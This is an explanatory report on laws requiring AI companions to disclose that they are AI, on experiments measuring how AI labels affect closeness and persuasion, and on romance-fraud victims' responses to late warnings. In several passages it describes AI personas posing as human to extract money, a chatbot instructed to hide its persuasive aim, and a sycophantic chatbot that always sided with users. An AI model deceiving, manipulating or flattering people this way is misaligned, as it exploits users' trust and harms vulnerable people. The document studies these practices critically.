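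The act requires disclosure by the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address what happens after that. The Commission considers a single prominent notice sufficient in most cases, but expects periodic reminders to be necessary where people may form emotional attachments, such as with AI companions. It does not set an interval for these reminders. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant".

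The Commission also expects systems to disclose on request and when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about what they are talking to. If a user wrote to Dana, "I can't wait until you finish your shift and we can meet", that ought to prompt a disclosure even though he hasn't asked. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to depending on what the user believes. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the act differently.

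China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Five government bodies issued them, Latham & Watkins reports, and they cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating while offering emotional care or companionship. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes that work assistants are among the exemptions. The draft of December 2025 required operators to tell users clearly that they were interacting with an AI, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

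### Sixty hours without a reminder

An adult who texts an AI companion for 40 minutes every evening for 90 days will spend 60 hours in total. If each evening is a separate interaction, the rules require at least the following notices.

| Rule | Opening notices | Timed reminders |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2019 bot law | 0, unless the bot misleads him to make a sale or win a vote | 0 |
| New York | 90 | 0 |
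| California SB 243 | 1 if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Washington, from January 2027 | 90 | 0 |
| Connecticut, from January 2027 | 90 | 0 |
| EU Article 50, with the Commission's guidelines | 1 to 90 | Some, at no fixed interval |

The EU range reflects two passages in the Commission's guidelines. In one, the Commission says a single notice before the first interaction is enough for most systems, and in the other it asks for at least one notice at the start of each "interactive session".

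He never sees a three-hour reminder because none of his evening sessions lasts that long. Connecticut requires an hourly reminder, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), but he never sees that either, and he would not have seen the two-hour prompt in China's draft. Someone who used the app for four hours on each of 13 Saturdays would get 13 three-hour reminders, even though their total of 52 hours is less than his. The timer therefore detects long sessions, which are a poor measure of how close a relationship has become.

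A child who chats for 40 minutes a day wouldn't get a timed reminder either, because California requires one for known minors after three hours and Washington after one. WSHU (2025) described New York's law as requiring a reminder every three hours, so a user with this habit would see only the daily opening notice.

The number of opening notices depends on how he spreads out the 40 minutes. If he wrote for ten minutes at four different times each day, New York would still require only 90 notices, because it limits the duty to one a day. Connecticut's phrase about frequency is similar, but it sets one a day as a minimum. Connecticut also requires a notice at the beginning of each interaction, so it could require 360.

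### When does an interaction end?

New York's law, California's SB 243 and Washington's law all leave a continuing interaction undefined, and the number of notices required in a text thread depends considerably on the definition. If a court treated the whole 90 days as one interaction, New York would require one opening notice and a reminder for every three hours. Counting only the hours spent chatting would give 60 / 3 = 20 reminders. Counting every hour of the 90 days would give 2,160 / 3 = 720, most of them while he was asleep or at work. No court is likely to choose 720, but the statute does not clearly settle whether he should get 90 opening notices with no reminders or one opening notice with 20 reminders.

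Washington's drafting history adds to the doubt. An earlier version, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required a notice at the beginning of the interaction, every three hours, and "whenever the user engages in a new session". The final law drops the new-session requirement. An operator could argue that legislators distinguished an interaction from a session and chose to require less. A more natural explanation may be that they thought the phrase redundant, and the law's stated aim of "clear and ongoing disclosure" supports a notice every day.

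The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026, would start on January 1, 2027. For adults, the operator would have to give notice that the user is talking to an AI at the first interaction of each calendar day, so nobody has to decide when a conversation began. It would also have to disclose this if a user asks, and either repeat the notice every three hours of a continuous interaction or display it permanently.

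The draft defines a continuous interaction as a sequence of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses", even across different threads or chatbot profiles. Nightly chats with Dana could well qualify, and changing her name or starting a new thread would not reset the timer. But the draft leaves unclear whether the three hours include the pauses, so many operators would probably choose the permanent label instead. That label would have to stay in view without scrolling, in type at least as large as any other text on the screen. This would rule out the small print that Gausen and colleagues found on two popular chatbots.

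An operator can show a permanent label only if it controls the screen. A companion that runs inside someone else's messaging app can usually disclose that it is an AI only by sending a message, which scrolls out of sight as the conversation continues. Meta's notice scrolled out of sight this way in the chat with Big sis Billie.

Even if the laws defined an interaction precisely, none of their disclosure schedules would depend on how many months the user has been writing, what he has confided or whether the companion has begun asking for money. New York requires the same daily disclosure on the second evening as it does two years later. The laws were not designed around whether repeating the disclosure does any good.

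### When everyone knows it is an AI

California requires notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. A companion app that advertises itself as AI and lets users design their own character would mislead few reasonable people, so its operator could argue that it owes an adult no notice, even three months into a romance. Washington, by contrast, requires disclosure in every context (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

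The test also doesn't account for how a particular user's beliefs change. Someone may install an app knowing that it is artificial and, after weeks of assurances, come to believe that a woman is behind it. That user has been misled, even though a reasonable person would not be.

The EU's exception for obvious AI systems could have had the same effect, as Frei and Sparzynski warned, but the European Commission's guidelines make that much less likely. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and would not allow it where vulnerable people may use the system and find it less obvious that it is an AI. The provider has to show that the exception applies. The Commission's examples of systems that qualify include coding tools available only to professional developers and characters in a single-player video game. A companion app open to everyone would have trouble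 meeting that standard.

### Penalties, lawsuits and federal law

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025). An operator that gave no notices for 90 days could face up to $1.35 million in penalties. In the EU, national authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and anyone can complain to an authority. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies.

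California and Washington let individuals sue. Under California's SB 243, a person injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's law works through the state's consumer protection act, which allows private suits (Mayer Brown, 2026). In California, a user who knew he was talking to an AI may struggle to use this right, because he would have to show how not being told had harmed him. A man who had believed that Dana was human would have a much stronger claim, but he would have to find her operator to sue.

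There seems to be no public penalty or judgment yet for a missing notice under the new laws. That isn't surprising, since New York's has applied for thirteen months, SB 243 for eleven and Article 50 for four. Breaches may also be hard to discover, because users who never see a notice may not know they were owed one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to publish a summary of a compliance audit. The final law requires no such audit, so detection depends largely on complaints, lawsuits and officials testing the apps.

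Federal law could still change these requirements. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold funding from states with burdensome rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that an executive order does not override state law as an act of Congress can. Most of the twelve companion laws passed after the order, which evidently did not deter many legislatures. The order also called for a federal law that would displace many state AI rules but keep those protecting children. Duties to notify adults might not be exempt.

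The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, was stricter. It would have required chatbots to disclose that they were AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. The man who chats for 40 minutes each evening would have seen two notices an evening, or 180 in 90 days, and this is the only one of these fixed schedules that would have interrupted him mid-conversation.

### Fraudsters and fake profiles

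On paper, New York's law covers a romance-baiting AI. The AI has all three features of a companion, and the statute's definition of an operator includes any person who provides such a system. A fraudster running Dana from a compound in Myanmar would therefore have to tell each target daily that she isn't human, which would ruin the fraud. Breaking the rule adds a civil penalty to crimes that already carry prison sentences, but New York would have to identify the fraudster and collect the money from abroad.

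In the EU, a fraudster might not have to disclose the use of AI if workers send the messages. The Commission excludes AI-written text from the disclosure requirement if a human has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent. The mere possibility of human review is not enough. This exclusion is reasonable for a customer service agent who uses a drafting tool, but it also describes fraud workers who send replies drafted by ChatGPT. If a man on a dating app lets an AI agent chat with his matches by itself, the agent's provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. Article 50 does not require him to mention the AI if he reads and sends each message himself.

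The companies that authorities could easily find have few disclosure duties. Article 50 does not require a messaging service that merely carries AI-written messages to disclose them. The Commission encourages such services to help people recognise AI content, and encourages developers of general-purpose models to include ways of identifying it in their models, but the article requires neither.

Regulators have had some success using ordinary deception law against businesses that ran fake correspondents themselves. In 2014 JDI Dating, a company in England that operated 18 dating sites, agreed to pay $616,165 in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). New members who had created a free profile soon received messages that appeared to come from interested people nearby, and had to pay for a subscription to reply. The messages came from computer-generated profiles that the company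 called "Virtual Cupids" and marked with a small symbol made from the letters V and C. The symbol was an early example of a label that gave users almost no information.

Two years later, the operators of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, paid about $1.6 million to settle claims by the FTC and several states over poor data security and fake profiles of women that had encouraged men to buy memberships. In both cases, customers were deceived into thinking a real woman wanted to meet them, which would have been just as unlawful if an employee had written every message. Applying deception law therefore doesn't require deciding how much of a message came from a machine. These cases also depended on the lie having led people to pay, so deception law offers less protection to someone who gave a fake friend only time and personal information.

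This law has been less effective against a platform that profits from other people's fake profiles. In 2019 the FTC sued Match Group, the owner of Match.com, alleging that it sold subscriptions using messages from accounts it had already flagged as probably fraudulent. A federal judge dismissed those claims in 2022 under Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. JDI wrote its own fake profiles, so Section 230 would not have protected it.

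## Does an AI label change how people feel and act at first contact?

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people respond differently to a correspondent once they know it is an AI. Many single-session experiments have tested this by measuring the label effect, the difference in how people respond to the same messages when researchers attribute them to an AI rather than a human. An AI label usually makes people feel slightly less close to the writer or less cared for. Its effects on what people believe and do are less consistent.

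### Separating the writer from the label

Suppose researchers had half of their volunteers chat with an AI and half with a person, and told each volunteer which one they were chatting with. If the AI group felt less close to their partner, the label might have put them off, or the AI might have written worse messages.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers vary the writer and the label separately. Some participants read AI text and some read human text, and within each group half are told an AI wrote it and half are told a person did. Researchers measure the label's effect by comparing people who read the same text under different labels, and they find out which writer did better by comparing people who read different texts under the same label. The drawback is that the researchers have to lie to half the participants.

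In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that these two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by either. Experiments therefore must vary both the actual author and the label, because one that used only accurate labels would have found no difference and missed both effects.

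Many experiments vary only the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that such designs can measure the effect of the label but not the effect of who actually made something. They therefore can't show whether an AI that discloses that it is an AI would be better or worse company than a person.

### Fifteen minutes of prepared answers

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) varied both the writer and the label. In it, 492 students at German universities each spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a supposed partner of the same gender. The questions came from a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Some students got small talk and others got "deep talk", such as questions about their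 most treasured memory.

The partner's answers were all written in advance. Students in a laboratory wrote the human answers, and Google's PaLM 2 model generated the AI answers in February 2024 in the roles of six invented students. Random waiting times made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

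When everyone believed that the partner was human, average closeness after deep talk was 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the human ones. After small talk, closeness was higher with the human answers (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. This fits the role of reciprocal self-disclosure in building closeness.

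The researchers then added participants who believed their deep-talk partner was an AI. The two figures in the last column follow from the averages the paper gives for each label and each writer.

| Who wrote the answers | Partner called human | Partner called AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

The AI's lead may not depend on the label. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", and the table seems to support this, but the study found no significant evidence that the label mattered more for the AI's answers than for the human ones (p = 0.155).

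Averaged over both writers, closeness was 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.015, so the label accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness that the other factors leave unexplained. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who believed their partner was human would feel closer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The true gap could be close to zero or almost twice as large, because the 95% confidence interval for partial eta squared runs from 0.00 to 0.05 and the gap grows roughly with the square root of that figure.

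Closeness also rose under the AI label, by about 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 when participants believed the partner was human. They first rated closeness after reading only the partner's name, age, home and field of study, and rated it again at the end. Roughly 0.27 of the final 0.45-point gap already existed before the first deep question, so the label seems to have reduced initial closeness more than it reduced the later increase.

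Participants received prepared answers that did not depend on what they wrote, and PaLM 2 was already outdated when the paper appeared. A current model in a live chat would probably do better. A live human might too, because the students in the laboratory had no partner's answers to respond to. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the label's effect than about whether people or machines are better at making friends.

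### Why some studies find more and others less

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a label effect across nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers labeled as written by either an AI or a human. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project by Zhao (2025), repeated one of these studies with a newer model and 272 people. It found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Zhao's participants still gave the replies labeled as AI more than 8 out of 10 for empathy.

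According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, an AI label lowered ratings of replies that expressed shared feeling or concern, but made almost no difference to ratings of replies that showed an understanding of someone's feelings. This is reasonable, since a program can recognise sadness, but "I'm sad for you" is harder to believe from a machine. Some participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even though that person would not reply.

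People may judge a human who gets help from an AI no more favorably than an AI alone. In one of the studies in Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from an AI instead of a human. They rated advice credited to both a human and an AI no higher than advice credited to an AI alone.

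*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. In a mock matchmaking service, 307 Germans and Canadians answered ten personal questions, then read the answers of a "perfect match" described as either a human or an AI. ChatGPT had written all the matches' answers. The label had no significant effect on closeness or romantic interest once the analysis accounted for how much participants liked those answers.

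However, participants liked the same answers less when they believed an AI had written them (5.09 against 5.39). Adjusting for liking therefore removes any effect the label has by making the answers less appealing. Without the adjustment, average closeness was 4.11 for the supposed human and 3.85 for the supposed AI, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. That gap is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as Kleinert and colleagues found, so the two studies don't really conflict.

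Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for someone facing a breakup, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, raters preferred the AI's advice and the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 participants, raters scored advice labeled "human" higher than advice labeled "AI" on overall quality (3.91 against 3.60) and emotional empathy (3.41 against 3.08), both on five-point scales. The actual author still affected rated quality more than the label did.

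The results of the two experiments may differ partly because many people missed the label in the first. The researchers excluded 31% of the original participants in that experiment because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions. For the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page with a picture of a person or a robot, and this share fell to 17%. In the matchmaking study, 192 of the 543 people recruited gave the wrong answer about whether their match was human or AI. Analyses that leave these people out measure a label's effect on people who take it in, so an easily overlooked notice in a real app would probably have less effect.

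Festor and colleagues chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and suggest that this may have weakened the bias against AI. Their participants were also judging advice to somebody else, whereas participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies had shared their own experiences. An AI label should matter more to people who want to be cared about, because it casts doubt on whether anyone cares.

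There is less evidence that prior attitudes explain the differences. People who thought well of AI gave higher ratings in both advice experiments, but accounting for these attitudes did not change the main results. In the matchmaking study, neither attitudes to AI nor loneliness predicted closeness.

### From feelings to conduct

People can think less of a source and still follow its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive. In another, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. To find out whether a label reduces influence, researchers have to measure whether people change their minds.

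Several experiments have tested this, always with AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), Americans read a message in favour of a policy. In two other studies, people debated a belief with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) covered conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs, and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) covered conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a chatbot argued for a policy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a real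 quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side.

| Experiment | People | What the other group saw | Did that group believe in a human? | Effect of the AI label on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | "Policy expert" | 89% did | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 | "Expert" | 45% clearly did | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | 554 | A named human role | Yes, after exclusions | 5.9 points less change of belief |
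| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | No label | No, 98–99% knew it was an AI | None of any size |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 | No label | Probably not | None detected |

Experiments that compare a labelled chatbot with an unlabelled one mainly show how a label affects people who already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot raised support for the policy it argued for by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group incorrectly remembered seeing a label.

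A third group in that experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. The other participants didn't know what the chatbot was trying to do. A man who knows that Dana is an AI may be in the same position if he doesn't know that her operator wants to sell him something.

Knowing about a bias in general may not be enough, though. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It slightly lowered trust, but people who saw it were just as sure they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise, than people who didn't. They also felt just as understood and cared for.

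The evidence on unaware users conflicts. In the policy experiment, messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label reduced this by only about one point compared with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. But those messages relied on facts and logic, and Gallegos and colleagues expect the label to reduce persuasion more when AI systems write personal, human-sounding appeals, as a correspondent like Dana would.

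Ballot and colleagues found that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points when people thought they were debating a human and by 7 when they thought it was an AI. The participants, who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, saw the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and who may have been harder to persuade. If these people's belief had fallen only as much as the AI group's, including them would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. Boissin and colleagues found no such gap, but their study was a weaker test of the label because it only implied that the "expert" was human, and 21% of the people who talked to the "expert" suspected it was an AI.

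Labels can also affect cooperation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated game with a human or a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage. Players remained biased against the bots even after the bots had cooperated with them.

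An AI label may affect persuasion and cooperation differently because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, while people cooperate partly because of what they expect from a partner or feel they owe them. A request for money from a supposed girlfriend is more like a call for cooperation than an argument about policy. If this explanation is right, the persuasion experiments may understate how much a label would protect an unaware user from such a request. No experiment in this group tested a request of this kind.

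Even when people keep talking, their behavior changes in smaller ways. Kleinert and colleagues found that participants wrote about 8% less to a partner they believed was an AI (182 words against 198), although what they wrote was just as personal. The researchers also had participants play a game in which they could entrust money to the partner, which would have been the most useful measure for fraud. But 47% of participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the analysis.

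### What a notice on the first day can do

A clear notice at first contact can correct a user's false belief that they are writing to a human. In the policy experiment, about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, and 98% of the people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label remembered it. The notice will probably also make the correspondent seem a little less close and caring to a user who didn't know it was an AI. It won't stop closeness from developing if the user keeps writing, and it will have very little effect on someone who already knows.

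The largest effect of an AI label may be that some people leave. These experiments could hardly measure that, because they paid people to complete a conversation. In *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, participants who could choose their source of empathy picked a human in about 60% of trials, even though they rated the AI's replies more highly when they chose them. A man on a dating site has a stronger reason to leave, since he wants a partner he can meet. If the notice "Dana is an AI" appears above her first message, he may never answer, however warm the message is.

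The results also don't show what happens over months. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, the label lowered closeness by about 0.27 points at the start and by another 0.18 during the exchange. If the label lowers only initial closeness, the gap might stay small or disappear as the correspondent becomes familiar. If it slowed the growth of closeness by 0.18 points in every session, the gap would exceed one point after five sessions. A single session can't distinguish these possibilities. Nor can it show the effect of disclosing later, because every participant in these experiments learned who the partner supposedly was before a relationship had formed.

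## Does disclosure still work once the relationship is established?

The man who believes Dana is a nurse may not learn that she is an AI until the fifth week, or the second year. By then he has told her things he has told nobody else, and he may have sent her money. Research on victims of romance fraud, who make a similar discovery, gives the best available idea of what he would do next. The man who picked Dana from a menu already knows she is an AI, and researchers disagree about whether it helps to keep reminding him.

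### What people do when someone tells them

In *I knew it was a scam*, Cross (2023) analysed 1,015 romance fraud reports made to an Australian government portal and identified five things that led people to recognise the fraud: another request for money, something odd in the messages, a check they had carried out, something the offender did, and a warning from a third party. Only the warning resembles disclosure. The reports can't show how often a warning fails, because someone who doesn't believe it has no reason to file a report.

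Letters from the Australian authorities give a better idea of that. In Western Australia, police and consumer officials look through records of money transfers to several African countries, set aside business payments and money for relatives, and write to the remaining senders that they are probably caught up in a fraud. According to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*, a state government page from 2014, about six in ten stop sending money after the first letter. Those who continue get a second, more detailed letter, and about 40% stop after that one. If the 40% refers to people who received the second letter, the two letters together are followed by a stop in

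0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

or about three quarters of cases. Results elsewhere in Australia were similar. Scamwatch, the national consumer regulator's website on fraud, reported that about 60% of the people who received its letters in 2014 stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks. Gizmodo Australia later gave a figure of 75%, after more than 6,000 letters.

None of these reports mentions a comparison group, so other causes probably explain some of the apparent effect. People run out of money or work out the truth unaided. Some recipients were not victims, and others may have switched to a payment method that the officials could not see. But even if a third of the recipients would have stopped anyway, the first letter would have stopped about 40% of the rest ((0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67). The authorities could have measured the effect properly by sending the letters in random order and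 comparing people who had received one with people still waiting.

Some victims of romance fraud keep paying after their bank warns them. FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by the UK's financial regulator, covers 60 confirmed frauds at six firms. In 42% of them, the victim gave the bank a misleading explanation for a payment, often under the fraudster's influence, and one victim supplied fabricated documents. Banks can alert the police, but firms told the regulator that even police intervention does not always end the fraudster's influence. One bank called a customer 11 times over six weeks, and another closed a victim's account after everything else had failed. Santander has a team for persuading customers that they are being scammed, and says this takes a day or a week in some cases and months in others. The regulator looked only at frauds that had succeeded, so its figures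 exaggerate how often warnings fail.

The successful interventions often gave customers a way to check for themselves. In one of the FCA cases, a member of staff sent a customer case studies of romance scams and asked them to look for similarities. When the bank called back, the customer had reached the right conclusion. Other staff helped customers search for the source of a profile photograph. A man who is simply told that Dana is not real has to choose between a stranger's word and hers, but if he finds her photograph under another name, he has seen the evidence himself.

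### Losing someone who never existed

Believing the warning does not always end the attachment. Buchanan and Whitty studied how the fraud affected the 20 people whose experiences Whitty's stage model is based on. Most found losing the relationship devastating, and some minded it more than losing the money. Two said they would pay to continue the relationship, although they knew it was not real. The police had already told one of these two, a heterosexual man, that he had been writing to a male criminal. One participant, Paul, was angry about the deception but "kind of missed the person that has been created".

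The interviews suggest several reasons for this, the first being grief. In a single day, the victim loses someone who wrote every morning and evening. Many described the fictitious partner as ideal, and some as a kind of therapist to whom they could say anything. Judy, whose husband had died some years earlier, recognised the stages of mourning from that experience.

Feelings also change more slowly than beliefs. Rose had kept the man's pictures in her house for a year. She had imagined him as the writer for so long that she still saw him writing the emails when she reread them, even after she accepted that it was a scam. She eventually tracked down the real man in the photographs, who had nothing to do with the fraud, and sent him romantic messages, but he wasn't interested.

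Cognitive dissonance helps explain the odder theories. Lucy could not imagine a criminal writing such kind messages, and wondered whether the man had been genuine at first and somebody had later taken over his account. This would fit the police evidence and still let her believe that the man she loved had been real.

Sunk costs (money or effort that a person can't get back) make it harder to stop, because stopping makes the loss final. Vera stayed in touch with her fraudster after the police told her about him, and said she wanted her money back. When the interviewer asked whether it was hard to break off the relationship, she said yes, because she cared about him and would be all alone again. She later planned to send him more money. She may have found it easier to say that she wanted her money back than that she cared about him and feared being alone.

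Shame then drives away the people who could help, and a victim with nobody else to confide in is much easier for the fraudster to influence. One woman broke with a close friend who had called the relationship a scam, and was too embarrassed to admit the friend had been right. Betty hid the fraud from her children because she had lost their inheritance. When she told them part of it, they stopped speaking to her. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, finds that concealment, late reporting and withdrawal from other people are common after emotionally manipulative scams.

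Fraudsters exploit all this in what Buchanan and Whitty call a second wave, which many of the interviewees experienced. Someone posing as a police officer offers to return the money for a fee. Someone posing as a bank manager says that the lover died on the way to the airport and that somebody must pay for the funeral. Or the fraudster confesses but says he fell in love along the way. Vera believed such a confession. Two other victims went back to online dating and fell for a new fraud. In 15% of the FCA cases, the customer had already been a victim of romance fraud or another payment scam at the same bank. This figure excludes earlier frauds at other banks.

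A survey by Buchanan and Whitty of 470 online daters whom a scammer had fooled gives a better sense of how common severe distress is. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had lost money averaged 5.72 for distress, and 40% chose the top answer, "very distressed over a long period". Those who had lost nothing averaged 3.55. Their most common answer was that the experience had not affected them at all, though a substantial number reported much more distress, and lonelier people tended to report more. The interviews had suggested that the amount lost made no difference, but in the survey, which is better evidence on this point, larger losses went with more distress (a rank correlation of 0.40). People who lost money had probably also been in deeper relationships, so the money may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

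Few of the 20 interviewees seemed to be coping, though Martina seemed to be doing best. One of her sons had gone to the bank with her and sorted out her finances, and her children told her to picture the criminal whenever she thought of the man she had loved. Some of the others had got little help from counsellors, who had never heard of the crime. In 2025, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre ran a pilot that let banks refer customers still involved in a romance scam to support organisations, but banks made only a limited number of referrals.

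### If the correspondent was a program

Hardly any direct evidence exists about people who find out late that a correspondent was an AI. The only evidence is a few remarks from participants in the seven-day texting experiment and the case of Robert Epstein, who worked out himself that "Ivana" was an AI. No published study seems to have followed people who found out after weeks or months.

Much of the fraud research should still apply. Like the fraud victims, the man writing to Dana would lose the daily messages, the confidant and the woman he had imagined. He would have the same reasons to feel ashamed, and perhaps another, since he might think it more foolish to fall for a machine than for a skilled criminal. But some of the interviewees' worst feelings came from the thought of a human audience. Judy had undressed on camera for her supposed lover and afterwards imagined a gang of men laughing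 at her. Someone who learned that only software had read his messages might feel less exposed, but he couldn't truthfully be told that if a fraudster ran the software.

The biggest difference may be that Dana can carry on after she is exposed. A fraudster normally disappears once the victim knows and refuses to pay. A company that runs an AI persona has no such reason to stop, and the persona can reply, "Yes, I'm an AI, but nothing between us has changed." Paul could not get back the woman he missed, whom a criminal had invented, but a man who missed Dana could write to her the same evening. He would then be an aware user, no longer deceived but still attached. It is impossible to say how many people would do so, but the two interviewees who wanted to pay for a relationship they knew to be false suggest that some would.

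Late disclosure therefore seems well worth making when money is at stake, because it will often stop the payments, especially if it comes from outside the conversation and includes something the person can check. It will change the person's feelings much less, at least at first, and they may need company and practical help more than further proof. Earlier disclosure would have been better in every respect, since the man would have had less to lose.

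### The argument against reminding people

New York's reminders go mostly to people who know they are using a companion chatbot. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that such reminders may be useless or harmful. Campos-Castillo explains the argument in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), a university interview, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises the paper. The argument rests partly on data and partly on inference.

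| Step in the argument | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users already know that the companion is an AI | Several studies, including the pair's own work on Replika users | Data |
| They become attached anyway | The same studies | Data, though these users might have been more attached if they had not known |
| People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them, and confiding increases attachment | Separate research on each claim | Data |
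| A reminder will therefore make them confide more | No study of reminders | Inference |
| Some users are sad that their companion is not human | Users' own accounts | Data |
| A reminder will therefore make isolated users feel more alone | No study of reminders | Inference |
| In extreme cases, a reminder could add to suicidal thoughts | A few individual deaths | Inference from cases with several possible causes |

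The first two steps are solid, and they refute the simplest argument for reminders, that people get attached because they forget they are talking to an AI. They don't show whether a reminder could weaken the attachment a little.

The claim about confidences is weaker. If users already know that the companion is an AI, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust its discretion. Kleinert and colleagues found no sign that an AI label made people's answers more personal, though they tested only a single session. The research that Frei and Sparzynski cite on greater openness compares people who know they are talking to an AI with people who don't, so it doesn't show how a reminder affects someone who already knows.

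The claim about distress is more plausible, because a reminder can hurt without telling anyone anything new. A widower knows that his wife is dead, but he still would not want a message about it every three hours. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of what people write to AI companions, told the chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. This sadness came up without a reminder, and it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that an official message would deepen it.

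*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* describes power-dependence theory, a sociological theory in which people depend on someone more when they have fewer other sources of what that person gives them. This explains why isolated users would be most at risk. A user with four close friends can read "this is an AI" and call one of them, but a user with none doesn't learn from it where else to go. The theory also suggests that reminders would not reduce dependence because they don't add an alternative.

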